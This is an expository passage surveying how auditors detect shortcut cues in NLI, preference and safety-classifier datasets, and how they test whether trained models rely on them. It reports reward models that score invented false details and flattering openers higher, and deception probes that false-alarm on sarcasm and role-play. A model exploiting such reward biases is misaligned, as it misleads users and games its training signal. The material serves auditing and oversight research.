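| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
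| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word appears once with each label, so seeing only one of the two words tells a model nothing about the label. If the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, both baselines stay at chance, while a full-input model can label every example correctly.

### A joint cue in SNLI

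Real datasets don't contain planted code words, so Feng and colleagues looked for a natural equivalent in SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only baseline one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. Since SNLI premises barely predict the label on their own, the noun helps only in combination with the hypothesis.

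In one example, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, but the model that was also given the word "camera" correctly predicted contradiction. This is probably because several similar training examples paired a premise ending in "camera" with a crying child, and all of those were contradictions. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person would not think that "camera" contradicts crying.

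Some of the gain may be legitimate, however. In the other example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. The premise is about a toy train, so the noun is real but incomplete evidence for the hypothesis.

### A joint cue in safety data

A similar cue could arise in safety data by accident. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are direct questions and half are requests for fiction. For the questions, the harmful responses are numbered instructions and the harmless ones are refusals in prose. For the fiction requests, the harmful responses are stories in prose, and the harmless ones decline and list other plots. Each of these four combinations makes up a quarter of the data.

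| Prompt type | Response style | Response-harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Numbered list | Harmful |
| Direct question | Prose | Harmless |
| Request for fiction | Numbered list | Harmless |
| Request for fiction | Prose | Harmful |

Half the responses to each type of prompt are harmful, and so are half the responses in each style. A baseline given only the prompt type or only the response style scores 50%, but one given both can score 100%. The prompt type provides 0 bits of usable information alone and 1 bit to a model that also has the response style. A baseline given the full text of the responses would score above 50% because the text contains real evidence of harm, but its score would not reveal the joint cue.

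Even an auditor who gives both features to a logistic regression could miss the cue. The regression has one weight per feature, and the best value for both weights is zero because neither feature favours a label by itself. The auditor can catch the cue by coding each feature as +1 or −1 and adding their product as a third feature. With direct questions and lists coded as +1, the product is +1 in both harmful rows and −1 in both harmless ones. A decision tree or a small neural network could also learn the combination.

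### Filtering data against a baseline

Dataset developers sometimes use baselines to remove easy examples, and Feng and colleagues warn that the resulting data may fool only those baselines. SWAG's developers built a multiple-choice dataset by selecting wrong answers that a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers could not distinguish from the right ones. BERT, a much stronger model that received the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Its score does not prove that artifacts remained, because BERT may have succeeded partly by understanding the text better. But the simple classifiers' failure is not evidence that the dataset is clean either, since the developers chose the examples to make them fail.

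Auditors could test more joint slices, but the number grows quickly. Ten summaries of the prompt and ten of the response already make 100 combinations. Feng and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every way a model could cheat.

### Searching for cues with executable rules

Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose the candidates. Their program, UNMASK, gives GPT-4o unlabeled examples in batches of 40 and asks for up to five surface patterns per batch. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as a check whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. On 5,000 MultiNLI examples, or 125 batches, it proposed 625 patterns, which is the maximum allowed, so the total doesn't measure how many patterns the data contains.

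Next, another language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each rule's description with what its code returned on the examples that prompted the rule. GPT-4o rewrites any rule whose output doesn't fit its description. The program also merges rules that have similar descriptions and match largely the same examples, leaving 172 rules.

The program then tests each rule against each label, using a two-by-two table of whether the rule matches and whether the example has the label. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so at a 5% threshold about 26 would pass by luck even if no rule predicted anything. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

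*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · *k* / *m*,

and accepts the *k* smallest. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to 5%. On MultiNLI, the largest p-value it accepted was about 0.004.

A rule must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high when the rule matches as when it does not. It must match at least five examples and then pass again on the 30% of the data that the program held back. The program then selects ten passing rules that differ from each other and score well on strength, coverage and precision.

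The tests so far examine only the data. To test whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, the program first checks examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label the pattern usually predicts. If the classifier gives these examples that label unusually often, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern. The program then uses the rule to check that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels each edited example without seeing the original label. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their correct label. The program counts the classifier as using the pattern if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the label the pattern usually predicts, by more than three points on average.

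This test can miss rare patterns. The strongest rule on MultiNLI, which pairs "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", failed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa, but only 27 distinct examples were available. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negation words did (7.9 points). Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so the models may still use this pattern.

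### RewardBench 2 and its base rates

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the data stages of their program on RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In every subset except Ties, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so a rule that matched responses at random would have a precision of 0.75 for "rejected" and 0.25 for "chosen".

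The published results fit these base rates. For example, square brackets in a mathematics response predict "chosen" with an odds ratio of 2.19 but a precision of 0.35. An odds ratio above 1 means that precision exceeds the base rate, so fewer than 35% of the responses were chosen.

| Subset | Rule | Predicts | Precision | Base rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Response has more than 300 words | Rejected | 0.82 | 0.75 | 6.39 |
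| Safety | Response opens with an apology or refusal | Chosen | 0.78 | 0.25 | 15.6 |
| Safety | Response contains numerals | Rejected | 0.82 | 0.75 | 2.38 |
| Safety | Prompt involves personal information and response refuses | Chosen | 1.00 | 0.25 | 161 |
| Math | Response offers to help "solve this step by step" | Chosen | 0.86 | 0.25 | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Response has section headers | Chosen | 0.47 | 0.25 | 2.83 |

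The precision of the rule about numerals is only seven points above its base rate, while the precision of the rule about apologetic openings is 53 points above. Without the base rates, the numeral rule would look slightly better.

Precision can also understate a cue. The length rule in Focus has a precision only seven points above its base rate too, but its odds ratio is much higher. Together, the rule's figures imply that about 90% of rejected responses and 60% of chosen ones have more than 300 words. A response of 300 words or fewer is therefore chosen about 58% of the time, more than twice the base rate for chosen responses, so shortness is the useful cue.

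In Focus, long answers with many bullet points are usually the rejected ones, so a reward model that favoured them would score lower. Ravuru and Srivastava link the Focus result to reward models' known preference for formatted answers, but that preference is the opposite of the pattern in Focus, and they tested no reward model on these data.

The way Malik and colleagues built the subsets explains much of the rest. For Safety, they grouped three responses that complied with one that did not, so refusal wording should predict the label. For Math, they checked by hand that the chosen answer was correct. The offer to solve a problem step by step may be a habit of one model that is often right. If so, every label would be correct, but a reward model could do well on some items by identifying that model's responses.

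The search found no significant rule among 95 candidates in Precise IF, the subset about following exact instructions, even though a program can compute the labels. Each prompt includes a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and Malik and colleagues used code to check whether the response obeyed it. A rule that works for one constraint is irrelevant to the next, so rules applied to the whole subset fail. The label depends on the constraint and the response together, and checking one against the other is the task itself. Malik and colleagues also took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, which removes any cue from differences in writing style between models.

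Results from Ties, where questions have several correct answers, need more caution. In one significant rule there, naming a Hogwarts house from *Harry Potter* predicts "chosen". Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to annotation noise, but the houses are probably correct answers to one of the 102 questions. Fisher's test treats these answers as independent, although they share a prompt. The program balances its data split by label but does not appear to keep all answers to a prompt on the same side, so answers to the same question could also confirm the rule on held-out data.

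### Finding features without proposing them first

Movva and colleagues look for cues in the responses before asking a language model to name them. They convert each response in a preference pair to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. GPT-5 writes a short description of each feature based on pairs in which that feature is strong. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

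Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets and found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as an earlier prompting-based method. In Chatbot Arena, refusing the request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 points, often because voters chose an unsafe answer instead. A reward model trained on this data picked the right response for only 8.9% of the Safety prompts in RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%. When they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned the cue, which the correlations alone would not have shown.

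A preference that depends on the prompt can look like a general one. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Most annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues think it more likely that sustainability was irrelevant to these prompts than that annotators disliked it. A reward model might still penalise sustainability where it is relevant. Their features use only the responses, because adding the prompt to the embeddings did not improve predictions. They suggest that the responses often reveal the relevant parts of the prompt.

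On average, the features predicted preferences with an area under the ROC curve of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. They account for about two thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. The features don't explain the remaining third, which could come from other cues, real quality or both.

### Searching a reward model directly

An auditor can also search for features that a trained reward model likes and people would not. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, did this for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. A language model makes a small edit to a response so that it has some attribute *A*, such as a closing "Hope this helps!". Two measurements follow:

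*R*(*A*) = average reward with *A* minus average reward without it,

*J*(*A*) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with *A*, counting ties as half.

The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of human judges. An attribute counts as a bias if *R*(*A*) is above 0 and *J*(*A*) is below 0.5.

The search covers one topic at a time. Six language models answer prompts on the topic, the reward model scores the answers, and another language model suggests attributes that might explain the high scores. The program measures these attributes, keeps those with the best combinations of high *R* and low *J*, requests four variations on each one it keeps, and repeats. Each search tests about 320 attributes. Wang and colleagues then tested the finalists on new prompts, using three different models to make the edits. Of 17 finalists from seven of the 20 topics, ten were significant on both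 measures.

The oddest finding was that the reward model often scores text higher when it has three spaces between words. The search found this by luck, because one of the sampled answers contained a typo.

| Attribute, in order of discovery | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
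| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

None of the sampled responses on this topic had triple spaces, so a baseline trained on ordinary responses could not have found this preference. The preference may do little harm, since a language model that never writes triple spaces won't be rewarded for them during training.

Invented facts are a more serious problem. The search found that the reward model gave higher rewards to responses with unsupported quotations from named officials when users asked about events that had never happened. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader attribute by hand: adding specific false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. The same reward model chose the accurate response for 84.6% of the prompts in RewardBench 2's Factuality subset, so a good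 benchmark score did not rule out this bias.

Across a broad mix of prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that the reward model favoured. For prompts asking for everyday how-to guides, the model also strongly favoured lists, which an average over all prompts would hide.

The definition excludes any bias that the judge shares. If both the reward model and Claude favour padded answers, *J*(*A*) will be above 0.5 and the search will discard padding as a candidate. This gap matters because there is evidence that AI judges favour length more than people do. Having people judge a sample of the discarded attributes would help to close it.

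### Cues that a search misses, and cues too small to matter

A search can test only the features its proposer suggests. Wang and colleagues tested a proposer by giving artificial bonuses to responses with a chosen feature, such as section headers, and checking whether the proposer suggested that feature. It did so most reliably when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many lacked it, but could easily miss features that were rare or present in nearly every response.

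The results also depend on which model proposes the patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their MultiNLI search with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in place of GPT-4o. It proposed nine of the ten patterns selected in the GPT-4o run, but the final ten from its run left out two that combined the premise with the hypothesis. Joint cues may therefore be especially easy to lose. UNMASK also cannot find cues such as topic or tone unless someone can express them as a line of code.

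Testing every combination is not a realistic alternative. A thousand simple features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If an auditor tested all the triples and divided the usual 5% threshold by their number, a cue would need a p-value below about 3 in 10 billion to pass.

Large datasets have the opposite problem, because even trivial cues become statistically significant. Suppose a rule applies to half of 100,000 preference pairs and picks the chosen response in 51% of that half. That is about 4.5 standard errors above chance, so the rule would pass a single significance test. But a baseline that used the rule and guessed on the other pairs would be only 50.5% accurate. A high odds ratio can also mislead when a rule rarely applies. The "always" and "never" rule has an odds ratio of about ten but matches roughly 0.4% of the MultiNLI examples, so it could raise a baseline's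 accuracy by only about 0.2 points over guessing.

Weak cues can still predict more together than any one does alone. The search found 163 significant rules in the Focus subset alone, many of them overlapping measures of length and formatting. Neither their number nor the strongest odds ratio shows how well they predict together. An auditor could measure this by training one classifier on all the rules, including products of prompt and response features, and testing it on prompts not used in the search.

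## Testing whether a trained model uses the cue

A full-input model could use any cue that a baseline finds, but it may still have learned the task properly, because it had the rest of the input to learn from. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A person shown only part of each example has to rely on the giveaways, but may learn the task properly when shown all of it.

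### Editing the context so that the label changes

Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa on SNLI and on δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which a model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa labelled 70% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone and 91% from the hypothesis and premise together. On δ-SNLI, it scored 65% from the new sentence alone and 82% from the full input.

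They selected test examples that either the partial-input RoBERTa or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They kept the sentence with the suspected cue and rewrote the context so that a different label became correct. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. A model that ignores the premise will give the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

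They wrote 600 of these edits by hand, half for each dataset. One of them made the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the old or the intended label. They agreed substantially (Cohen's κ of 0.78 and 0.76). The table shows the full-input RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples, with 50 examples per cell.

| Correct label before the edit | Entailment after | Neutral after | Contradiction after |
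|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On δ-SNLI, accuracy was 75% in one direction and 76% in the other. The word-based model, which also received the full input, scored only 16% on the SNLI edits and 24.3% on the δ-SNLI edits, so the vocabulary of the new contexts did not reveal the answer.

RoBERTa clearly used the premise in most cases, but the "they don't" in the paper's title is a little too strong. The model averaged 73% accuracy on the SNLI edits, compared with its usual 91%, and got fewer than half right when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. It may have kept answering "neutral" because the hypothesis contained the kind of added detail typical of neutral hypotheses, even when the new premise confirmed that detail. The edited examples may also be harder than the originals.

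### Replacing part of the input at random

Writing edits by hand limits how many models and datasets researchers can test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a simpler version. They keep the hypothesis but replace its premise with one from another example chosen at random. The two sentences are then nearly always unrelated, so the correct label is "neutral". They use only examples the model had not originally labelled neutral, and try five random premises for each. The score is how often the prediction changes, so a model that ignored the premise would score 0%.

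The method also works for any task with a label for unrelated inputs, such as "not a paraphrase" or "no answer". Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swaps by hand in each of ten datasets and found that the label should have changed in 92% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset. They dropped SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of its swaps. Many SNLI captions mention a man, a woman or a child, so two random sentences often seem to describe the same person.

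| Dataset | Task | Predictions that changed, across fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Inference | 97.0% to 100% |
| MultiNLI | Inference | 46.9% to 81.8% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase detection | 78.7% to 100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 97.6% to 99.5% |

The lowest MultiNLI score came from a model that had learned the task poorly, and the next lowest was 64.3%. Even so, many models kept their answer at least a quarter of the time after the premise became irrelevant.

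A strong partial-input baseline did not reliably predict an inattentive full-input model. On MultiNLI, the best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label, and the full-input models were often inattentive. On the reading comprehension datasets, partial-input baselines beat the equivalent guess by 32 to 71 points, yet the full-input models detected more than 95% of the swaps. Only weak baselines were informative, since models trained on datasets with little partial-input signal were mostly attentive.

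Accuracy did not predict how often a model changed its answer after a swap either. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 53.7% on MultiNLI and changed its answer after 92.9% of swaps. With three examples per label, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed its answer after only 62.0% of swaps.

A high score on this test is weaker evidence than a high score on hand-written edits. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could pass by checking whether the two texts share words, because random pairs rarely do. Testing a reward model with random prompts has the same weakness. RMGAP, where every response is on topic, is closer to what Srikanth and Rudinger did.

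### Four tests on failure-attribution benchmarks

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) test both the data and the model. Like Naagarajan and Streif, they study how to diagnose failed agent runs, using a judge that predicts which step or agent was at fault. Here *X* is a run with steps *x*₁ to *x*_T, *f* is the judge, and *A*(*f*) is the share of runs in which the judge's answer matches the annotation.

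Their name for training a baseline on a slice is input restriction. A predictor *h* receives only part of the run, *r*(*X*). Most of their predictors give each step a score *s* and choose

the step *t* with the highest *s*(*x*_t, *t*, *T*).

A logistic regression of this kind, using only the words of each step, found the error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. It did so even though it cannot compare one step with another, which finding the error should require. An even simpler rule, which ignores the wording and picks the last step that contains any reasoning, was right in 310 runs (99.7%). The benchmark's developers caused each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue, and the later steps recorded no reasoning.

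Cue following tests whether a judge uses that pattern. Let *c*(*X*) be the step the cue indicates and τ an edit that moves the cue without moving the error. Among runs where the judge originally answered *c*(*X*) and the edit moved the cue, the follow rate is

*F* = share of runs in which *f*(τ(*X*)) = *c*(τ(*X*)).

Xu and Gao moved the cue to the final step by filling in the empty reasoning fields after the error. One version used the same generic sentence every time. In the other, a language model wrote a sentence about the purpose of each action. They tested both versions on judges that had never seen the benchmark's labels and on two small models fine-tuned on those labels, each trained twice.

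| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100%, 99.7% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

Task-related reasoning lowered scores by at most 9 points for the judges without fine-tuning and by 31 to 99 points for the fine-tuned judges. Much of the fine-tuned judges' large apparent advantage over GPT-4.1 depended on where the reasoning stopped.

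The follow rate alone would not have shown this. At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to the final step, where the cue had been moved. Most of the wrong answers were other steps after the error. Because a model can depend on a cue without following it to its new position, Xu and Gao also report the loss in accuracy.

Two controls make it unlikely that the extra text caused the losses. The word-based regression, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9.0 points. Xu and Gao also added the generic sentence before the error, which leaves the cue in place, and the two fine-tuned judges they tested lost no points. However, the generic sentence was sometimes too weak to reveal a problem. One fine-tuned Qwen3-8B lost 1.3 points when they added it after the error, but 30.9 points when they added task-related reasoning instead.

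### Gains, losses and the mix of examples

The third test is residual accuracy, the model's accuracy where the baseline is wrong, which Xu and Gao relate to the overall scores. If *G* is the share of all examples that only the model gets right, and *L* the share that only the baseline gets right, then

*A*(*f*) − *A*(*h*) = *G* − *L*.

On AFTraj, another of the benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one step at a time each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 56.8%. This shows that it could find many errors without the classifier's cues.

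Residual accuracy can also overstate a model's performance, because it ignores the cases that the rule gets right and the model gets wrong. On a set of 168 video-agent runs, GPT-4.1 found 60% of the errors that the rule "choose the last step" missed. But it also missed 39 errors that the rule found, and it scored 7.1 points lower than the rule overall. On ALFAgent, residual accuracy is nearly useless because the rule about reasoning leaves only one run to test.

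The fourth test, aggregation, checks whether a ranking depends on the mix of examples or on the metric. On AFTraj, the classifier led GPT-4.1 by 17.6 points on errors that the developers had injected and trailed by 34.5 points on natural ones. If injected errors have weight *w*, the classifier's lead is

17.6*w* − 34.5(1 − *w*),

which is zero at about *w* = 0.66. Injected errors make up 66% of the test set, so the tie is a product of how the developers assembled it. On Aegis, the third benchmark, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on micro-F1, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer had to name exactly the right set of agents, the scores were 1.5% and 20.7%.

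### The four tests for reward models and safety classifiers

The tests carry over with small changes.

| Test | Reward model | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input restriction | Predict the chosen response from length or from the responses alone | Predict response harm from the prompt or from refusal phrases |
| Cue following | Give the cue to the other response and count changed choices | Add or remove the phrase and count changed verdicts |
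| Residual accuracy | Score the pairs in which annotators chose the shorter response | Score harmful refusals and harmless compliant responses |
| Aggregation | Vary the shares of chat, safety and reasoning pairs | Vary the shares of refusals and of harmless prompts |

Unlike a 30-step run, a preference pair has only two possible answers. A judge that changes its answer on the run can choose almost any other step, but a reward model that changes its answer must choose the other response, which now contains the cue. The follow rate therefore cannot show whether the model followed the cue or was confused by the edit, so a control edit is essential. The same is true of a classifier with two labels.

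Gains and losses are just as useful for preference pairs. The two hypothetical reward models in the earlier example of 2,000 pairs both scored 72%, 14 points above the length rule. Model A, which was equally accurate whether the preferred response was longer or shorter, gained 30.25 points over the rule and lost 16.25. Model B, which usually chose the longer response, gained 16.9 and lost 2.9.

Residual accuracy can test a model only on the kinds of examples a dataset contains. On WildGuardMix's harmful prompts, the refusal rule mislabels only compliant, harmless responses, so a guard model's residual accuracy does not show how the model would label a refusal followed by harmful instructions. A cue edit can create such examples.

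Labelling errors are also more common among the examples that a baseline gets wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-label dataset are wrong, and a baseline matches the true label 90% of the time, whether or not the recorded label is correct. The baseline will disagree with the recorded label on 14% of examples, and nearly a third of these will be labelling errors. Even a model that always predicts the true label would therefore have a residual accuracy of only 68%.

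### Reward margins and preference flips

For a reward model, let the reward margin be *m* = *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) before a cue edit and *m*′ after it. The margin change is *m*′ − *m*. The flip rate is the share of edited pairs in which the preference flips, meaning that *m* and *m*′ have opposite signs.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use similar measurements during training. Fixed rules produce several plainer versions of each chosen response, for example by removing headings, cutting repetition or replacing confident stock phrases. If *m*′_k is the margin with version *k*, the pair's sensitivity score is

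*s* = average of |*m* − *m*′_k| + μ × (share of versions with *m*′_k < 0),

where μ sets the penalty for negative margins. Pairs with high scores then count for less in the Bradley-Terry loss, with a weight of 1 − *s* but never less than 0.1.

This raised accuracy on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where surface style is a poor guide to quality. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3-8B. When Liu and colleagues instead computed the smaller model's sensitivity scores once, before training, its accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%. This fits the idea that reliance depends on the model and its stage of training, and cannot be worked out from the data alone.

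An audit needs a stricter measure than this score. Taking the absolute value hides whether removing a feature raised or lowered the margin. A negative *m*′_k also counts against a pair that the model had already ranked wrongly, even though removing the feature didn't flip the ranking. The method has no control edit, and it changes only the chosen response, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### A worked example with a control edit

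In the earlier egg example, suppose a reward model gives "About ten minutes for a firm yolk" a score of 2.0 and "Eggs are a good source of protein" a score of 0.8. The auditor suspects that the model rewards flattery. The cue edit adds "Great question!" to the start of the worse response, and the control edit adds "Here is a reply." in the same place.

| Version of the rejected response | Its score | Margin | Margin change | Probability that the chosen response wins |
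|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 1.2 | – | 77% |
| "Great question!" added | 2.3 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 43% |
| "Here is a reply." added | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 71% |

Only the flattering opening flips the preference. It moves the margin by 1.5 points, but the neutral opening moves it by 0.3, so the best estimate of the effect of flattery is 1.2 points.

One pair is weak evidence, so the auditor would repeat both edits on many pairs. If the cue edit flipped 72 of 400 preferences and the control edit flipped 20, the flip rates would be 18% and 5%, a difference of 13 percentage points. The auditor should also report margin changes, because a model with wide margins can rely heavily on a cue and still have a low flip rate. For example, the same shift of 1.5 would not flip a pair with a margin of 4. Reward models use different scales, so to compare them the auditor has to divide each model's margin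 changes by the standard deviation of its margins.

Comparing the cue's effect with the effect of a real mistake is also useful. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) does this for a learned reward, using four versions of each answer: the original, one with an error, one with a harmless prefix, and one with both. Averaging the error's effect over the versions with and without the prefix separates the two influences. The error lowered the reward in every domain, and its effect was larger than the prefix's. In the egg example, the auditor could change "ten minutes" to "two minutes". If that lowered the score by only 0.4, flattery would affect the score three times as much as the wrong cooking time.

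### What makes a cue edit valid

Edits to a response must not change its correct label. Padding can change the label by adding a new claim, and shortening can change it by removing a useful one. Liu and colleagues reject an edited response if it shares too few words with the original, and they require edits to mathematics and code to keep every number. These checks catch major damage, but they would miss the deletion of a single "not".

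The edit should also change only one feature, which is hard when a language model does the rewriting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they asked it to change. Suppose a response with both the cue and some typos scores 1.0, where the cue adds 0.4 and the typos subtract 0.5. A rewrite that removes the cue also fixes the typos, so it scores 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the cue lowers the score.

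Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time to put the cue back, and then compare the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite scores 1.5 and the first 1.1, which gives the correct effect of 0.4. For a response *y* that starts with the cue, the estimate is

*r*(*x*, Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *r*(*x*, Re(*y*, 0)),

where Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite without the cue and Re(*y*, 1) a rewrite with it. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is unbiased under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the cue, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the cue's effect. The first assumption would probably fail for length, since a model that expands a response is more likely to add claims than one that shortens it.

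Another check is to test a cue in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for explanations that each name a feature that might make a reward model score one response above another. The test adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both parts. A plausible cue, even one proposed by a strong language model, is often not one that the reward model uses.

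The control text should be neutral, about as long as the cue, and in the same place. The tests of refusal phrases in guard models used neutral sentences as controls. When the cue is length, the auditor needs a different control, because any added sentence makes the response longer. The auditor could use a paraphrase with the same number of words, which shows how much the score changes when only the wording changes.

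Finally, people should check a sample of the edits, ideally without knowing the original label or the model's output. Xu and Gao reviewed 72 of their 6,540 added passages and accepted 71. They also judged 56 of 60 paraphrases to be equivalent to the originals and the other four to differ slightly. If the 72 passages were a simple random sample, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7.5%. A rate that high could account for a difference of two or three points, but it would matter little beside a loss of 31. Ravuru and Srivastava's human check of UNMASK's edits had a similar purpose.

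### False alarms from deception probes

Auditors can apply the same reasoning to tools that read a model's internal activations, such as deception probes, which are small classifiers trained on those activations to detect when the model is being deceptive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B on text that resembled deception but that they labelled honest. One probe was trained on data from instructions to complete facts truthfully or falsely, and the other on data from role-play in which a character had a reason to lie.

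Some tests asked the model to be sarcastic or to play "wrong answers only", in which false statements deceive nobody. Others asked it to speak as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, recite a lying character's line as an actor, or translate that line into Spanish.

| Type of honest text | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", recital | 87% to 100% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the other |
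| Visiting alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to falsehood, role-play or deception as a topic, rather than to an intention to deceive. The lower rates for translation and paraphrase suggest that a deceptive sentence in the text is not always enough to trigger a probe. The model reproduces a character's lie in both recital and translation, but it is asked to play the character only in recital.

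Every test example was honest, so a probe that flagged all text would have a 100% false-alarm rate without relying on any of these cues. An auditor should therefore also report the false-alarm rate on ordinary honest text and the share of real deception detected at the same threshold. The researchers averaged the probes' scores over whole responses, but the fact-completion probe had learned from unfinished statements, and this mismatch may have changed its error rate. The label also needs a clear definition, because a developer who wants to detect any false statement would count many of the sarcastic answers as correct detections.

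## Repairing the data or model, and reporting the audit

Developers can correct for a cue in the training data, during training, or in the finished model's scores. Later repairs usually take less effort, but they can use less information. For example, new training examples can teach a model how to judge pairs in which the longer response is worse, whereas a correction to finished scores can only subtract an estimate of length's effect.

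### Balancing, collecting and filtering data

Balancing makes a cue equally common under each label. In the earlier example of 2,000 preference pairs, annotators chose the longer response in 1,160 and the shorter one in 840. With a training set like this, developers could drop 320 of the 1,160 pairs at random, which costs 16% of the data. They could also keep every pair and count each of the 1,160 as 0.72 of a pair. In general, an example with cue value *c* and label *y* gets the weight

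*w* = P(*c*) · P(*y*) / P(*c*, *y*),

which is below 1 for combinations that are more common than they would be if the cue and the label were unrelated.

Balancing the dataset as a whole so that longer and shorter responses win equally often may not be enough, because the longer response may still win more often when the gap in length is wide. Developers can instead balance the data at each length difference, as Singhal and colleagues did with WebGPT.

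Weights cannot help when a combination never occurs, as with harmful refusals in WildGuardMix, because the formula would divide by zero. Developers would have to write the missing responses, which could introduce a new cue. If one language model writes all the harmful refusals, a guard model may learn to recognise that language model's style, so the language model should write some harmless refusals too.

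For preference data, developers can add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the cue. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a proof by Moya and colleagues that ties reduce reliance on such cues without harming what the model learns about quality. The proof covers a simple log-linear model. Truly equal pairs are also hard to make, for the same reasons that cue edits are.

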